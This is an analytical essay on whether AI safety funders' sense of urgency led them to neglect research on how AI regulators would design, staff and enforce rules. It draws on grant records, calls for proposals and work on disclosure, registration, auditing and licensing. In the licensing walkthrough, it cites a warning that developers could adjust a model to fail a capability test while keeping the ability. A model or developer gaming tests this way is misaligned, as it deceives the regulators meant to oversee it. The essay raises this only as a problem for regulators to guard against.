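# Did Urgency Crowd Out Research on How AI Regulators Would Work?

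## The claim and the funders it is about

Some wealthy donors fund work to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. One criticism is that these donors thought time was short, so they paid to place people in government, campaign for laws and write policy proposals, and neglected slower research on how an AI regulator would do its job. According to this criticism, much of the groundwork on design, staffing and enforcement was missing when governments began to set up AI bodies.

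### Who the funders are

AI safety funders are philanthropies and donors whose AI grants aim mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, such as a pathogen engineered with a model's help or a system that its developers can no longer control. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest. It researches causes and recommends grants. Most of the $7 billion it has given to all its causes came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Other donors supply a growing minority of the money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from these other donors in 2025.

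Coefficient Giving's AI spending rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing new people into the field), and the post does not give a separate figure for policy. Much of the money clearly went elsewhere, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety grants alone at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million.

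The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek grants or make them, sets Coefficient beside the other funders. These are the six largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
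| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |

The compiler warns that the numbers are often best guesses and that some money may appear in two rows, because one funder gives through another. Adding up all eleven funders on the list gives roughly $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient supplied a little over 70 percent, and about $1.8 billion for 2026, of which it would supply about 56 percent. (Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than the *Bulletin*'s. Using it brings the 2025 share to about 70 percent, so not much hangs on the difference.)

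Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. On the *Bulletin*'s figures, that was right for 2025, with Longview as the exception, but it is already out of date for 2026. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, and he argues that one dominant funder's blind spots become points of failure for everyone who relies on it. He acknowledges his own interest, since he sells advice to donors and runs a fund. But Coefficient conceded much the same in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which invited other donors to "correct our blind spots" and gave its own slowness to fund technical safety work as an example. This doesn't show that regulator research was a blind spot, but if Coefficient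 rated such research low, a scholar who wanted to do it had few other AI safety funders to ask.

The criticism leaves out many foundations that pay for work on AI. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *10 Ways Funders Can Address Generative AI Now*, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, contrasted funders concerned with AI's longer-term effects, including Open Philanthropy, with the Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett Foundations and Omidyar Network, which were building capacity to deal with a wide range of technologies. Those foundations could also have paid for research on AI regulators. If they did, the gap is smaller than the critics suppose, regardless of what the AI safety funders paid for.

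New money may soon reduce Coefficient's share further. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock market listings of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the total will go to AI safety. The criticism is about the years before this money, when one couple's fortune paid for most of the field.

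### Two kinds of urgency

"Time is short" can mean that a policy window is open, a brief period when political attention makes a previously impossible law or institution possible. It can also refer to short timelines, the belief that AI able to transform society will arrive within a few years. A person can hold either belief without the other.

Windows can reopen, as the last three years show. In November 2023 the UK hosted an "AI Safety Summit". By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* treats the change as the best illustration of how far political interest had fallen. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer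 who writes on AI policy, describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials after that. The White House, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, issued an executive order calling for a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to evaluate new models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Attention returned about fourteen months after the Paris summit, but it produced a voluntary programme rather than a regulator.

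Someone whose urgency comes only from policy windows has a good reason to hurry a bill through while legislators are listening. They have no reason to drop a three-year study of enforcement, because it will still be useful when attention returns, and the quiet period is the obvious time to do it. Short timelines give a stronger reason to drop slow work. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a study that takes five will be too late for the decisions that matter most, and a later election won't bring another chance to use it.

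Both points need qualifying. A window may reopen on worse terms, once parties and candidates have taken their positions. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), an appeal to people with new AI wealth, argues this about the US midterm elections, claiming that a dollar spent in 2026 can get things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. Short timelines are also uncertain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that if AI takes longer to arrive, people who want to make it go well will have more resources and a better understanding of what to do, so their work may achieve more than it would if AI arrived soon. A donor who is unsure when AI will arrive therefore has reason to keep funding some slow work.

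People often treat policy windows and deadlines as the same thing. OpenAI's *AI policy window*, from September 2026, describes a "closing window" for safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them. A window that closes for that reason is really a deadline. How good an excuse a funder has for neglecting slow research depends partly on which of the two it had in mind.

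### What a law leaves to the regulator

Most of the details of a regulator's work are settled after a law passes. The law creates an agency or picks an existing one, grants it powers, and states in fairly general terms what companies must do. The agency then writes more detailed rules. In the United States, as AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains, most agencies must publish a draft rule and take public comments on it, and courts can review their decisions. Officials then have to find violations, prove them and impose penalties. All this can take years, and an agency has very little to enforce until it defines the terms that set out what companies must do. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that a company must report, according to the Institute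 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

An agency also can't use a power that its statute doesn't grant, however good its staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty have an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests models and advises government, but that none of the institutes named in the documents has enforcement powers. An agency can also have a power but lack the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a proposal that would require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to submit each model to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effect would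 depend on how quickly CAISI's staff and tools could test models.

Regulator research covers questions such as which legal powers an agency needs, how it will catch and punish violations, and what staff, computing power and access it needs to judge AI systems for itself.

### The claim in five premises

Taken apart, the criticism consists of five premises.

1. AI safety funders acted on urgency, whether they had a policy window or short timelines in mind.
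2. They therefore preferred placement (training people and helping them into government and policy jobs), advocacy (persuading officials, legislators or the public to adopt a policy) and policy proposals (documents that say what a rule should require).
3. Regulator research was thin.
4. Urgency caused the thinness.
5. The thinness did harm, in that AI regulators worked worse than they would have with more research behind them.

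Premise 4 claims that urgency crowded out research on regulators, so it depends on what would have happened without the urgency. That research might have been thin anyway, perhaps because there was hardly any AI regulator to study or because few scholars found the subject attractive. Lack of money looks like a poor explanation. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, the economist Scott Wallsten proposes an independent institute for the theory of AI governance. It would have about fourteen resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year, under 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. If urgency crowded anything out, it more likely did so by taking up people's time, which Coefficient says is its main constraint.

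Premises 2 and 3 also overlap somewhat. Placement can build a regulator's technical capacity, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy supports now. A critic has to explain why those experts would not be suitable.

No single author seems to have set out all five premises. The claim combines partial statements from people who agree on little else, and most of those statements concern premise 3. Wallsten comes closest to making the whole claim. He holds that the deeper problem is a lack of analytical foundations, and that the longer governments build on untested ones, the harder those will be to replace, which covers premises 3 and 5. But he criticizes the state of the field rather than donors' haste, and much of what he wants (a shared vocabulary, models of competition between developers) goes beyond research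 on regulators. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes a related complaint about neglect of the institutions that produce and implement rules, and Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, make one about technical research.

Others point to narrower gaps. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* calls for measures of regulators' performance, such as how fast they investigate and whether they have enough staff, and compares these with the numerical capital requirements that the Basel accords set for banks. Its author calls this one of the most important gaps to fill. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reviews the scholarship and finds that studies of AI policy have largely looked at one kind of output or one stage of implementation at a time. It also cites a check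 of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements, though agencies may have met some of the others without publishing a record of it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes regulation, complains in *Rules for Robots* that proposals for an AI agency or for licences often lack concrete detail about how the mechanism would work. The complaint suits its case, but it is the same observation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, from the other camp, provides a small example in *RTFB*, where he went through a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would have created a new federal AI agency. The bill set out procedures for making rules, but he skipped them because he presumed they were standard boilerplate, and told his readers that he might have missed something.

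Premise 1 rests mostly on what funders have said about themselves. Premise 4, the causal step, has no clear author at all.

There are three replies:

- The research could wait, because an agency can learn or commission most of what it needs once it exists, so little harm came of the delay (against premise 5).
- The research happened anyway, some of it with AI safety funders' money (against premise 3).
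- Funders bought too much research and too little advocacy, which is the opposite of the charge (against premise 2).

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, argues that funders have funded too much research. He accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but thinks that work is largely done and that advocacy can't be put off any longer. *The current bottleneck is political will* locates the shortage in the beliefs of perhaps 100 to 1,000 decision-makers, which directly contradicts Wallsten. Yet Green-Lowe also complains that most governance research is too abstract to help much in politics, and he lists "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has fleshed out. He blames this on the love of research and the critics blame it on hurry, but both describe proposals that lack working detail.

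## What counts as research on how a regulator works

A proposal can lack working detail in many ways, so testing the claim that research on regulators was thin requires a list of the details a regulator has to settle. These details fall under agency design, enforcement and technical capacity.

### The questions an agency has to answer

Agency design is the choice of an agency's legal powers, jurisdiction, leadership, funding and relation to courts and legislature. To settle who is covered, an official needs some way to identify frontier models, such as the computing power used to train them, and someone has to decide whether the rule applies to a company that only adapts another company's model. Agency design also determines what the agency may demand to see, such as test results, training data and perhaps the model itself. Lawmakers also have to choose between a new agency and an existing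 one. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, lists eight US federal agencies that already oversee some use of AI, from medical devices to hiring software. A new agency would have to coordinate with all of them or take over some of their powers.

Research on enforcement covers how a regulator finds, proves and punishes violations. One question is whether inspections are done by the agency's own staff or by an auditor whom the company pays. Another is what evidence holds up in court. A test result is weak evidence if the company has since changed the model and nobody can repeat the test. A third is which penalties deter violations. Guha and colleagues point to the US rule that sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database. Sponsors can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late, yet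 a study of a sample of trials found almost 55 percent in violation, and officials had shied away from punishing anyone.

A regulator needs technical capacity to judge AI systems for itself, so it has to decide whom to hire and what to pay them. According to figures that Guha and colleagues cite, fewer than one percent of people who finished a PhD in AI in 2022 went into public service. An agency that needs thirty good testers therefore has to know what would persuade them to come, and whether it can borrow people from the companies it oversees without losing its independence.

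Regulator research is work that tries to answer one of these questions for an agency that oversees AI. A policy proposal may cover the same topics, but it only has to state what the agency should do. Research gives evidence that the agency could do it, or shows that it couldn't. The evidence might come from case law, another agency's record, interviews with inspectors or an experiment.

### Rules and the infrastructure behind them

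Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, makes a related distinction between substance and legal infrastructure. She argues that most work on AI governance is about substance, meaning which limits and checks to put on AI. Legal infrastructure is the rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and carry them out. A ban on releasing models that help people make bioweapons would be substance, and the office that keeps track of which models exist would be infrastructure.

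One is a register of frontier models, which Hadfield proposed in July 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work, so they would share the work of enforcement. The government could make a model illegal to buy by suspending its registration. The register's staff would build up expertise, and Hadfield hopes that they could become the "seed crystal" of any later agency.

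Her second example is registering and identifying AI agents, systems that carry out a plan largely on their own, for instance by ordering stock or signing contracts. A supplier cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register a name and an address for receiving legal papers. A register of agents would tie each one to an accountable person or firm. If legislators some day let agents own property and be sued directly, the register would also record what they own.

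The third, regulatory markets, comes from Hadfield's work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a bioweapon than existing tools do. It would then license private firms to work out the tests and requirements to achieve them. The firms would compete for customers, every AI developer would have to sign up with one, and a firm whose methods fell short would lose its licence. The nearest existing body is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and she acknowledges that some scholars think it has become something like a government agency.

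The distinction is useful, though it doesn't match regulator research exactly. Legal infrastructure also includes courts and the legal status of agents. The three examples are mostly proposals, which she supports with the history of registers for land, companies, cars and people. She says regulatory markets depend entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators. She thinks that would be easier than regulating developers, because officials can judge an outcome without knowing how to achieve it. This looks doubtful in the bioweapons example, where much of the difficulty is measuring whether a model has raised the risk. She also leaves some design questions open, such as whether a buyer's software could check a model's registration each time it uses the model. Building and testing such a check would be regulator research.

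### What makes four common proposals hard to carry out

Guha and colleagues come closest to a general method for this kind of work. They assess the technical and institutional feasibility of the four most common proposals for AI regulation. A proposal is technically feasible if the engineering methods it needs exist and are agreed on, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to write and implement the rule. They leave out political feasibility, meaning whether Congress would pass the proposal.

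**Disclosure** means that companies publish information about their systems. It is the easiest of the four to start, since an agency can demand everything "material" without understanding much about AI. But some of the information may not exist, because researchers do not agree on how to explain why a model gave a particular answer, and developers can't reliably forecast what harm a system will do. Someone also has to check what companies publish. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave up random sampling of food labels, US government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Even among the government's own agencies, when a 2020 executive order told them to publish lists of how they use AI, at best half of those with known uses did so. The border agency initially left out its facial scanning system because it did not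 classify the system as AI.

**Registration** means that companies report to the government, which usually bans the use of unregistered models. The difficulty is choosing criteria that track risk. Officials can check computing power fairly easily, but small models keep catching up with larger ones. A test of dangerous capabilities fits the purpose better, except that a model can gain capabilities after it has registered, when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Companies will also design around a threshold: when the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, the chipmaker Nvidia designed a slower one that fell just under the limit. And officials may lack the authority or staff for the detailed audits that would show whether a company's statements are true. Hadfield's rule for buyers would catch a model with no registration, but not one with a false registration.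 (Cuéllar, her co-author on the register, is also an author of this article, so the two do not come from opposing camps.)

**Auditing** means verifying a system against a rule or standard. Regulators want audits to measure properties such as privacy or robustness, but the available methods fall far short of that. At the time of writing, no US agency was well placed to do the audits itself. Outside auditors could do them if they were independent, which in accounting means that they receive nothing from the company except the audit fee. A stricter definition would rule out the fee too.

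**Licensing** means that a company needs permission before it develops or releases a model. It has all the problems of registration, and the agency must also set standards for granting and withdrawing permission. Crash tests work for cars because they imitate real accidents. Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it comes out, so it is much less clear what a test should imitate. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the same work, estimates that the agency, the criteria and the standards would take "months, if not years" to establish. Licensing may also shut out small developers, who can least afford the cost.

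The same Stanford HAI brief attributes proposals that may distract, fail or backfire to "hurried calls to regulate". It criticizes the haste of everyone who was calling for AI regulation in 2023, but doesn't mention who funded them. Some of the article's evidence is also dated. Its doubts about whether chatbots add to the risk of bioweapons rest partly on a comparison of ChatGPT with Wikipedia, and models have changed a great deal since. The findings on feasibility don't depend on that comparison, because an agency has to define which models it covers however great the danger is.

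### A licence from application to revocation

Suppose that Congress requires a licence for the wide release of any frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed such a licence as one option. The paper had 24 authors, including Hadfield, from AI companies, universities and think tanks. An agency running the scheme would face roughly this sequence.

1. **Deciding who needs a licence.** The agency must know which measurable features of a model go with danger. It has to turn them into a definition that a company can apply to itself in advance, revise the definition as smaller models improve, and find the companies that should have applied and didn't, including foreign ones.

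2. **Receiving the application.** Officials need to know which documents and what kind of access will let them judge the model, and they must keep trade secrets safe. They also have to confirm that the model they are examining is the one that customers will get. Hadfield notes that this is hard for an outsider who can only send the model prompts, because such a tester cannot see which filters the company has added or whether it later changes the model.

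3. **Testing.** The agency must know which results are too dangerous to allow, and needs people and computing power to produce those results itself. It must also allow for deception. Guha and colleagues warn that developers who want to avoid registration could adjust a model so that it fails a test of ability while keeping the ability, and a licence applicant would have the same motive. The objection in AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* is that if developers with full access can't predict or remove their models' failures, it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to promise safety. It is a weaker reason against refusing a licence to a model that has plainly failed a test.

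4. **Reaching a decision.** The agency must know how long it can take. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to about ten months for standard applications, but researchers suspect that some of the saving came from accepting weaker evidence. Developers now release frontier models every few months. A refusal also has to survive a lawsuit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The agency would also have to show that it had kept within its authority and followed the required procedures.

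5. **Handling updates.** Companies change their models after release, often to fix faults. The agency must know how much an update alters a model's behaviour, and say which changes need a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe certain future changes in their first application, so that the original approval covers them. This works for limited changes over time, but not for using the device on a different group of patients.

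6. **Watching the licence holder.** The agency needs a way to hear about trouble, whether from incident reports, inspections or employees, and must be able to match each report to a particular model and version. Staff must also sort the serious reports from the rest.

7. **Punishing and revoking.** Officials must know which breaches deserve a warning, which a fine and which the loss of the licence, and what evidence supports each. US law generally requires them to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before they revoke, with exceptions for wilful violations and for public safety. Then the revocation has to work in practice. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency also needs a plan for hospitals or banks that have come to depend on the model.

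None of this proves licensing is impossible. The FDA approved 950 AI medical devices between 1995 and August 2024. But each device does a fairly narrow job, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models.

### Hard cases at the boundary

*Frontier AI Regulation* belongs mainly among the policy proposals. It names three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. It also discusses the preconditions of enforcement, calls for building expertise, and warns against both overregulating and moving too slowly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of frontier AI is not precise enough for regulatory use, so who would need a licence was still an open question. An appendix on what a regulatory definition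 would require counts as a small piece of agency design, but otherwise the paper identifies the right questions and leaves others to answer them. A critic can fairly cite it as evidence that people in the field knew in 2023 what was missing.

Technical work on evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, is harder to place. A regulator can't test models without them, but most evaluations would look the same if no regulator existed, since developers also want to know what their models can do. A study that measures how well a model writes malicious code is evaluation research. Such research also counts as research on how a regulator works when it addresses problems a regulator would face, such as how much access an inspector needs before a test is reliable, or whether two laboratories that run the same test get the same result. By this standard, a small part of the field counts,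 though someone who thinks good tests are the main thing a regulator lacks could reasonably count much more.

Studies of how agencies use AI mostly don't count as research on how an AI regulator would work, because an agency can be good at using software to sort benefit claims without knowing how to inspect an AI company. Some of these studies are still relevant. For a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, some thirty Stanford students spent over a year listing the ways agencies use AI. Guha and colleagues cite that slow inventory as evidence that a disclosure rule is hard to carry out. Studies of how agencies recruit technical staff would also matter to an AI regulator, whatever the staff were hired to do.

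Legal analysis such as Mark and Scher's counts where it addresses which powers a court would let an agency use. Their paper also covers classifying AI research as secret, which is further from a regulator's daily work.

The largest body of borderline work is about regulation in other fields. Scholars have studied drug approval, nuclear licensing and financial audits for decades, and much of the evidence in Guha and colleagues comes from that literature. If all of it counts, nobody could call regulator research thin. But an AI agency can't learn from a study of drug trials what to do about a model that changes every month. It is sensible to count work that applies the older research to AI, but not the older research itself, which an AI regulator could draw on whether or not AI safety funders paid for anything.

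Whether the criticism holds depends on these choices. If only work on one of the agency's own problems counts, the claim that research was thin has a good chance of being right. If every evaluation counts, along with every proposal that has a paragraph on enforcement, the research looks plentiful. The criticism relies on a contrast between paying for proposals and paying for research, and under this broader definition that contrast mostly disappears. Even under the narrower definition, a count of papers could mislead, because the work might cluster on testing models while hardly anyone studied how to revoke a licence.

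## What funders said about urgency and what they paid for

The evidence for the first two premises comes from what donors said they wanted and what they then funded. Most of it concerns the largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

### From "the coming decades" to "the next few years"

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, explained its funding choices in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He began with a policy window that opened as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a task force, whose report described how Soviet nuclear weapons might fall into the wrong hands. Its lead author briefed two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled that they built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. By 2013 the programme that Congress went on to fund had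 got rid of more than 7,600 warheads. The research was ready when the senators needed it, and the critics wish the same had been true of research on AI regulators.

Muehlhauser told the story only to show that governing a technology can matter a great deal. The rest of his post expresses little urgency. He expected the AI systems that worried him "in the coming decades", and his main difficulty was that he often could not tell whether a goal such as tighter regulation would reduce the risk or increase it. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. It also supported scholarships and career advice for capable people, training for governments, and work towards a few goals it had come to trust. So it was already paying to develop people and institutions in 2020, and it gave uncertainty as its reason.

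Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), give much the same account of the early years. In 2016 the organisation had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, which is a reason to start work but hardly a reason to rush. They describe the present quite differently. Society has to build new fields of science and practice "on a deadline", they write, and AI safety has neither the tens of thousands of researchers that climate science has nor the decades of experience behind nuclear safety. They respond with fellowships, career programmes, workshops and courses. Here the step from urgency to training people is explicit, just as the critics say. (The same essay also lists research on the problems governments face in regulating the riskiest models among the work that its authors value.)

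In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told other donors that they had a "narrow window of opportunity". This is the most quoted phrase, but it comes from an appeal for money and doesn't reveal much about how Coefficient chose its own grants. The phrase did imply a deadline, based on what AI models could already do rather than on a policy window. GPT-5, for example, had reached the level at which OpenAI treats a model as a high risk for biological and chemical misuse. But the four reasons Coefficient gave for donating would be nearly as good if transformative AI were thirty years away: Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, does not fund every good opportunity; policy groups need a variety of donors; new donors might correct Coefficient's mistakes; and the field has too little money for the size of the risk.

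Berger's annual letter of March 2026 is more informative, because in it he describes changing his mind. He had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and it hadn't. Coefficient Giving's leaders had been paying more attention to short timelines "in recent months", he wrote, but for now they were still spreading their bets across many possible futures. By September 2026 the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking was writing that transformative AI might arrive "within the next few years". Under the changes Coefficient Giving described, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Urgency about AI was only one motive for giving faster. The organisation also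 expects many new donors and wants its grantees to have hired and planned by the time their money comes.

The documents therefore firmly support premise 1 only from 2025 onwards, and by then several governments had already set up their AI institutes. The staff who chose AI grants may have felt the urgency before the leadership did, as Berger says he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. But blaming urgency for what Open Philanthropy neglected in 2021 or 2022 goes beyond what the organisation said at the time.

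The latest statement also complicates the charge. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, joined Coefficient Giving in July 2026 as managing director of public policy, with US AI policy among his responsibilities (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney thinks that researchers at AI companies may be right that AI could begin to improve itself within one or two years, and he wants to strengthen institutions in response. He argues that large policy changes come in sudden bursts after events like the 2001 attacks or the launch of Sputnik. Because nobody can predict the next one, he says, legislators need vetted ideas "on the shelf", with the implementation details and legislative language worked out in advance. Otherwise they will choose among panic, symbolic laws and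 rules written by industry.

This is nearly the critics' own position, and Watney reaches it by arguing from urgency. He also comes close to an admission when he lists problems that include state capacity (a government's ability to carry out what it decides) and regulatory reform, and says that Coefficient has not done as much past work on some of them. He does not specify which. His examples of what to build include an AI accident investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, and a reserve of technical staff with quick security clearances who could move between companies and government. But he is not asking mainly for research. He estimates that CAISI, the government's testing centre, would need about $84 million a year to carry out its role in the president's AI plan, and he blames the shortfall on inertia and low political interest. To overcome these, he recommends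 policy entrepreneurship, which is closer to advocacy than to research.

### The 2024 call for governance proposals

A call for proposals is a better test than an essay because it tells strangers what the funder will consider. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, which it opened in 2024 for work on AI governance, had six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as model evaluations and ways of tracking computing power
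- policy development
- policies for frontier AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis of how the risks might unfold

The call's headings do not include agency design, enforcement or public administration, so a professor who studies how inspectors do their jobs could conclude that the call did not cover their work.

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals left room for research on how AI regulation would work in practice. Under policy development, it asked for proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement. Under law, it asked for "concrete legal tools" for carrying out broader ideas. Research projects could flesh out policy options along with "strategies for their implementation". Applicants could also take an existing proposal and set out what would have to be in place first, or argue that nobody could carry it out. Historical studies of past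 attempts to manage dangerous technologies were welcome too. The study by Guha and colleagues of whether four kinds of AI regulation are feasible would clearly have qualified, and so would a study of how an agency might revoke a licence.

The call included seven examples of the research it might fund. One was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 24-author paper that identified many of the problems a regulator would face but left them for others to solve. The other six were about trends in computing power, evaluating models for extreme risks, the semiconductor supply chain, chips with built-in controls, abilities that emerge as models grow, and tort law. Very little of this research would tell an agency how to do its work. The work on chips comes closest, because built-in controls might help an agency enforce a rule about computing power. Research on regulators was therefore eligible, but the examples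 were unlikely to prompt applicants to propose it.

Some of the terms also favoured shorter projects. A first grant to a project or organisation typically lasted one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and could be renewed. That is enough for a legal analysis or a set of interviews, but it is less suited to following an agency for five years, which would mean counting on renewal. Other terms suited academics quite well, because Open Philanthropy preferred people with a research record who worked at an established institution.

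Open Philanthropy soon had more applications than its staff could handle. On 16 October 2024 it announced that, instead of closing the call, it would raise its standard and reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. It didn't break down the applications by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected any studies of regulators, or whether anyone had proposed one.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the same call under the new name, closed on 25 January 2026. Its text still gave the next fifteen years as an example of "soon". The organisation said that its staff would spend more time looking for gaps themselves. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of staff wrote more bluntly that, as timelines shortened, Coefficient had shifted towards important gaps for which it had not received good applications, and that it had to close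 the call to do so.

This is the clearest case of urgency changing what governance researchers could apply for, because it removed the most obvious way for an unknown scholar to propose a study of enforcement. It might not have reduced the amount of such research, since a funder looking for gaps could find this one. One gap the staff member mentions is specialised auditors, whom a regulator might well need.

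### Thirty-seven early grants

Muehlhauser's 2020 post ends with a list of all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance, beginning in 2015. There are 37, of which 17 date from 2020 alone. For each he guessed how much of the money supported governance: over 90 percent for 22 of the grants, between 35 and 90 percent for four, and less than 35 percent for eleven. Sorting them by recipient, and by what the post says about some of them, gives this result:

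| Type of recipient or work | Grants | Over 90% governance | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 12 | 6 | Oxford and its Future of Humanity Institute (6), AI Impacts (2), MIT, Yale, UCLA, George Mason |
| Think tanks, consultancies and similar policy bodies | 11 | 11 | Center for a New American Security (4), seven others |
| Training and advice for governments | 4 | 4 | Wilson Center (3), CSET |
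| Careers and scholarships | 4 | 1 | 80,000 Hours (3), a scholarship programme |
| Other organisations | 6 | 0 | Future of Life Institute (4), OpenAI, Electronic Frontier Foundation |

By this count, 23 of the 37 grants went to universities, research institutes, think tanks and other bodies that mainly produce analysis. At most eight were for training or careers. If the second premise means that Open Philanthropy preferred placement to research in general, it looks wrong for these years.

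The claim that urgency crowded out research holds up better if it means research on regulators. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how AI would develop, which abilities could transform society, and which goals were worth pursuing. Those questions all come before how an agency would work. The likeliest exception is a 2017 grant to UCLA for two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, though their research topic isn't in the list of grants. Open Philanthropy could in principle have funded another law professor, so its own priorities are a likelier explanation for the gap than any dislike of research.

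The method has serious limits. It counts grants, not dollars, so funding a few months of one scholar's time counts as much as supporting a whole centre. It also sorts grants by recipient, though a think tank can use the same grant for a paper, a seminar for congressional staff and a fellow's salary. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is in the training row because Muehlhauser named it as an example of training and advice for governments. But it is also a research centre, and moving it would leave three grants in the training row. Advocacy hardly appears in the count. Muehlhauser put "research and advocacy" in one category and gave as examples two reports on how to gain assurance that an AI system is safe.

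Coefficient's later essays name far fewer grants, which it chose to impress donors or recruits. The October 2025 appeal describes nine areas of past work that Coefficient considers successes. Three are sources of information (tests of dangerous abilities, Epoch AI's data on AI progress and CSET's datasets). Two are technical safety research, and one is policy research by the Center for a New American Security and RAND on securing chips and models. The other three are scholarships and training. None is a campaign for a law or a study of an agency.

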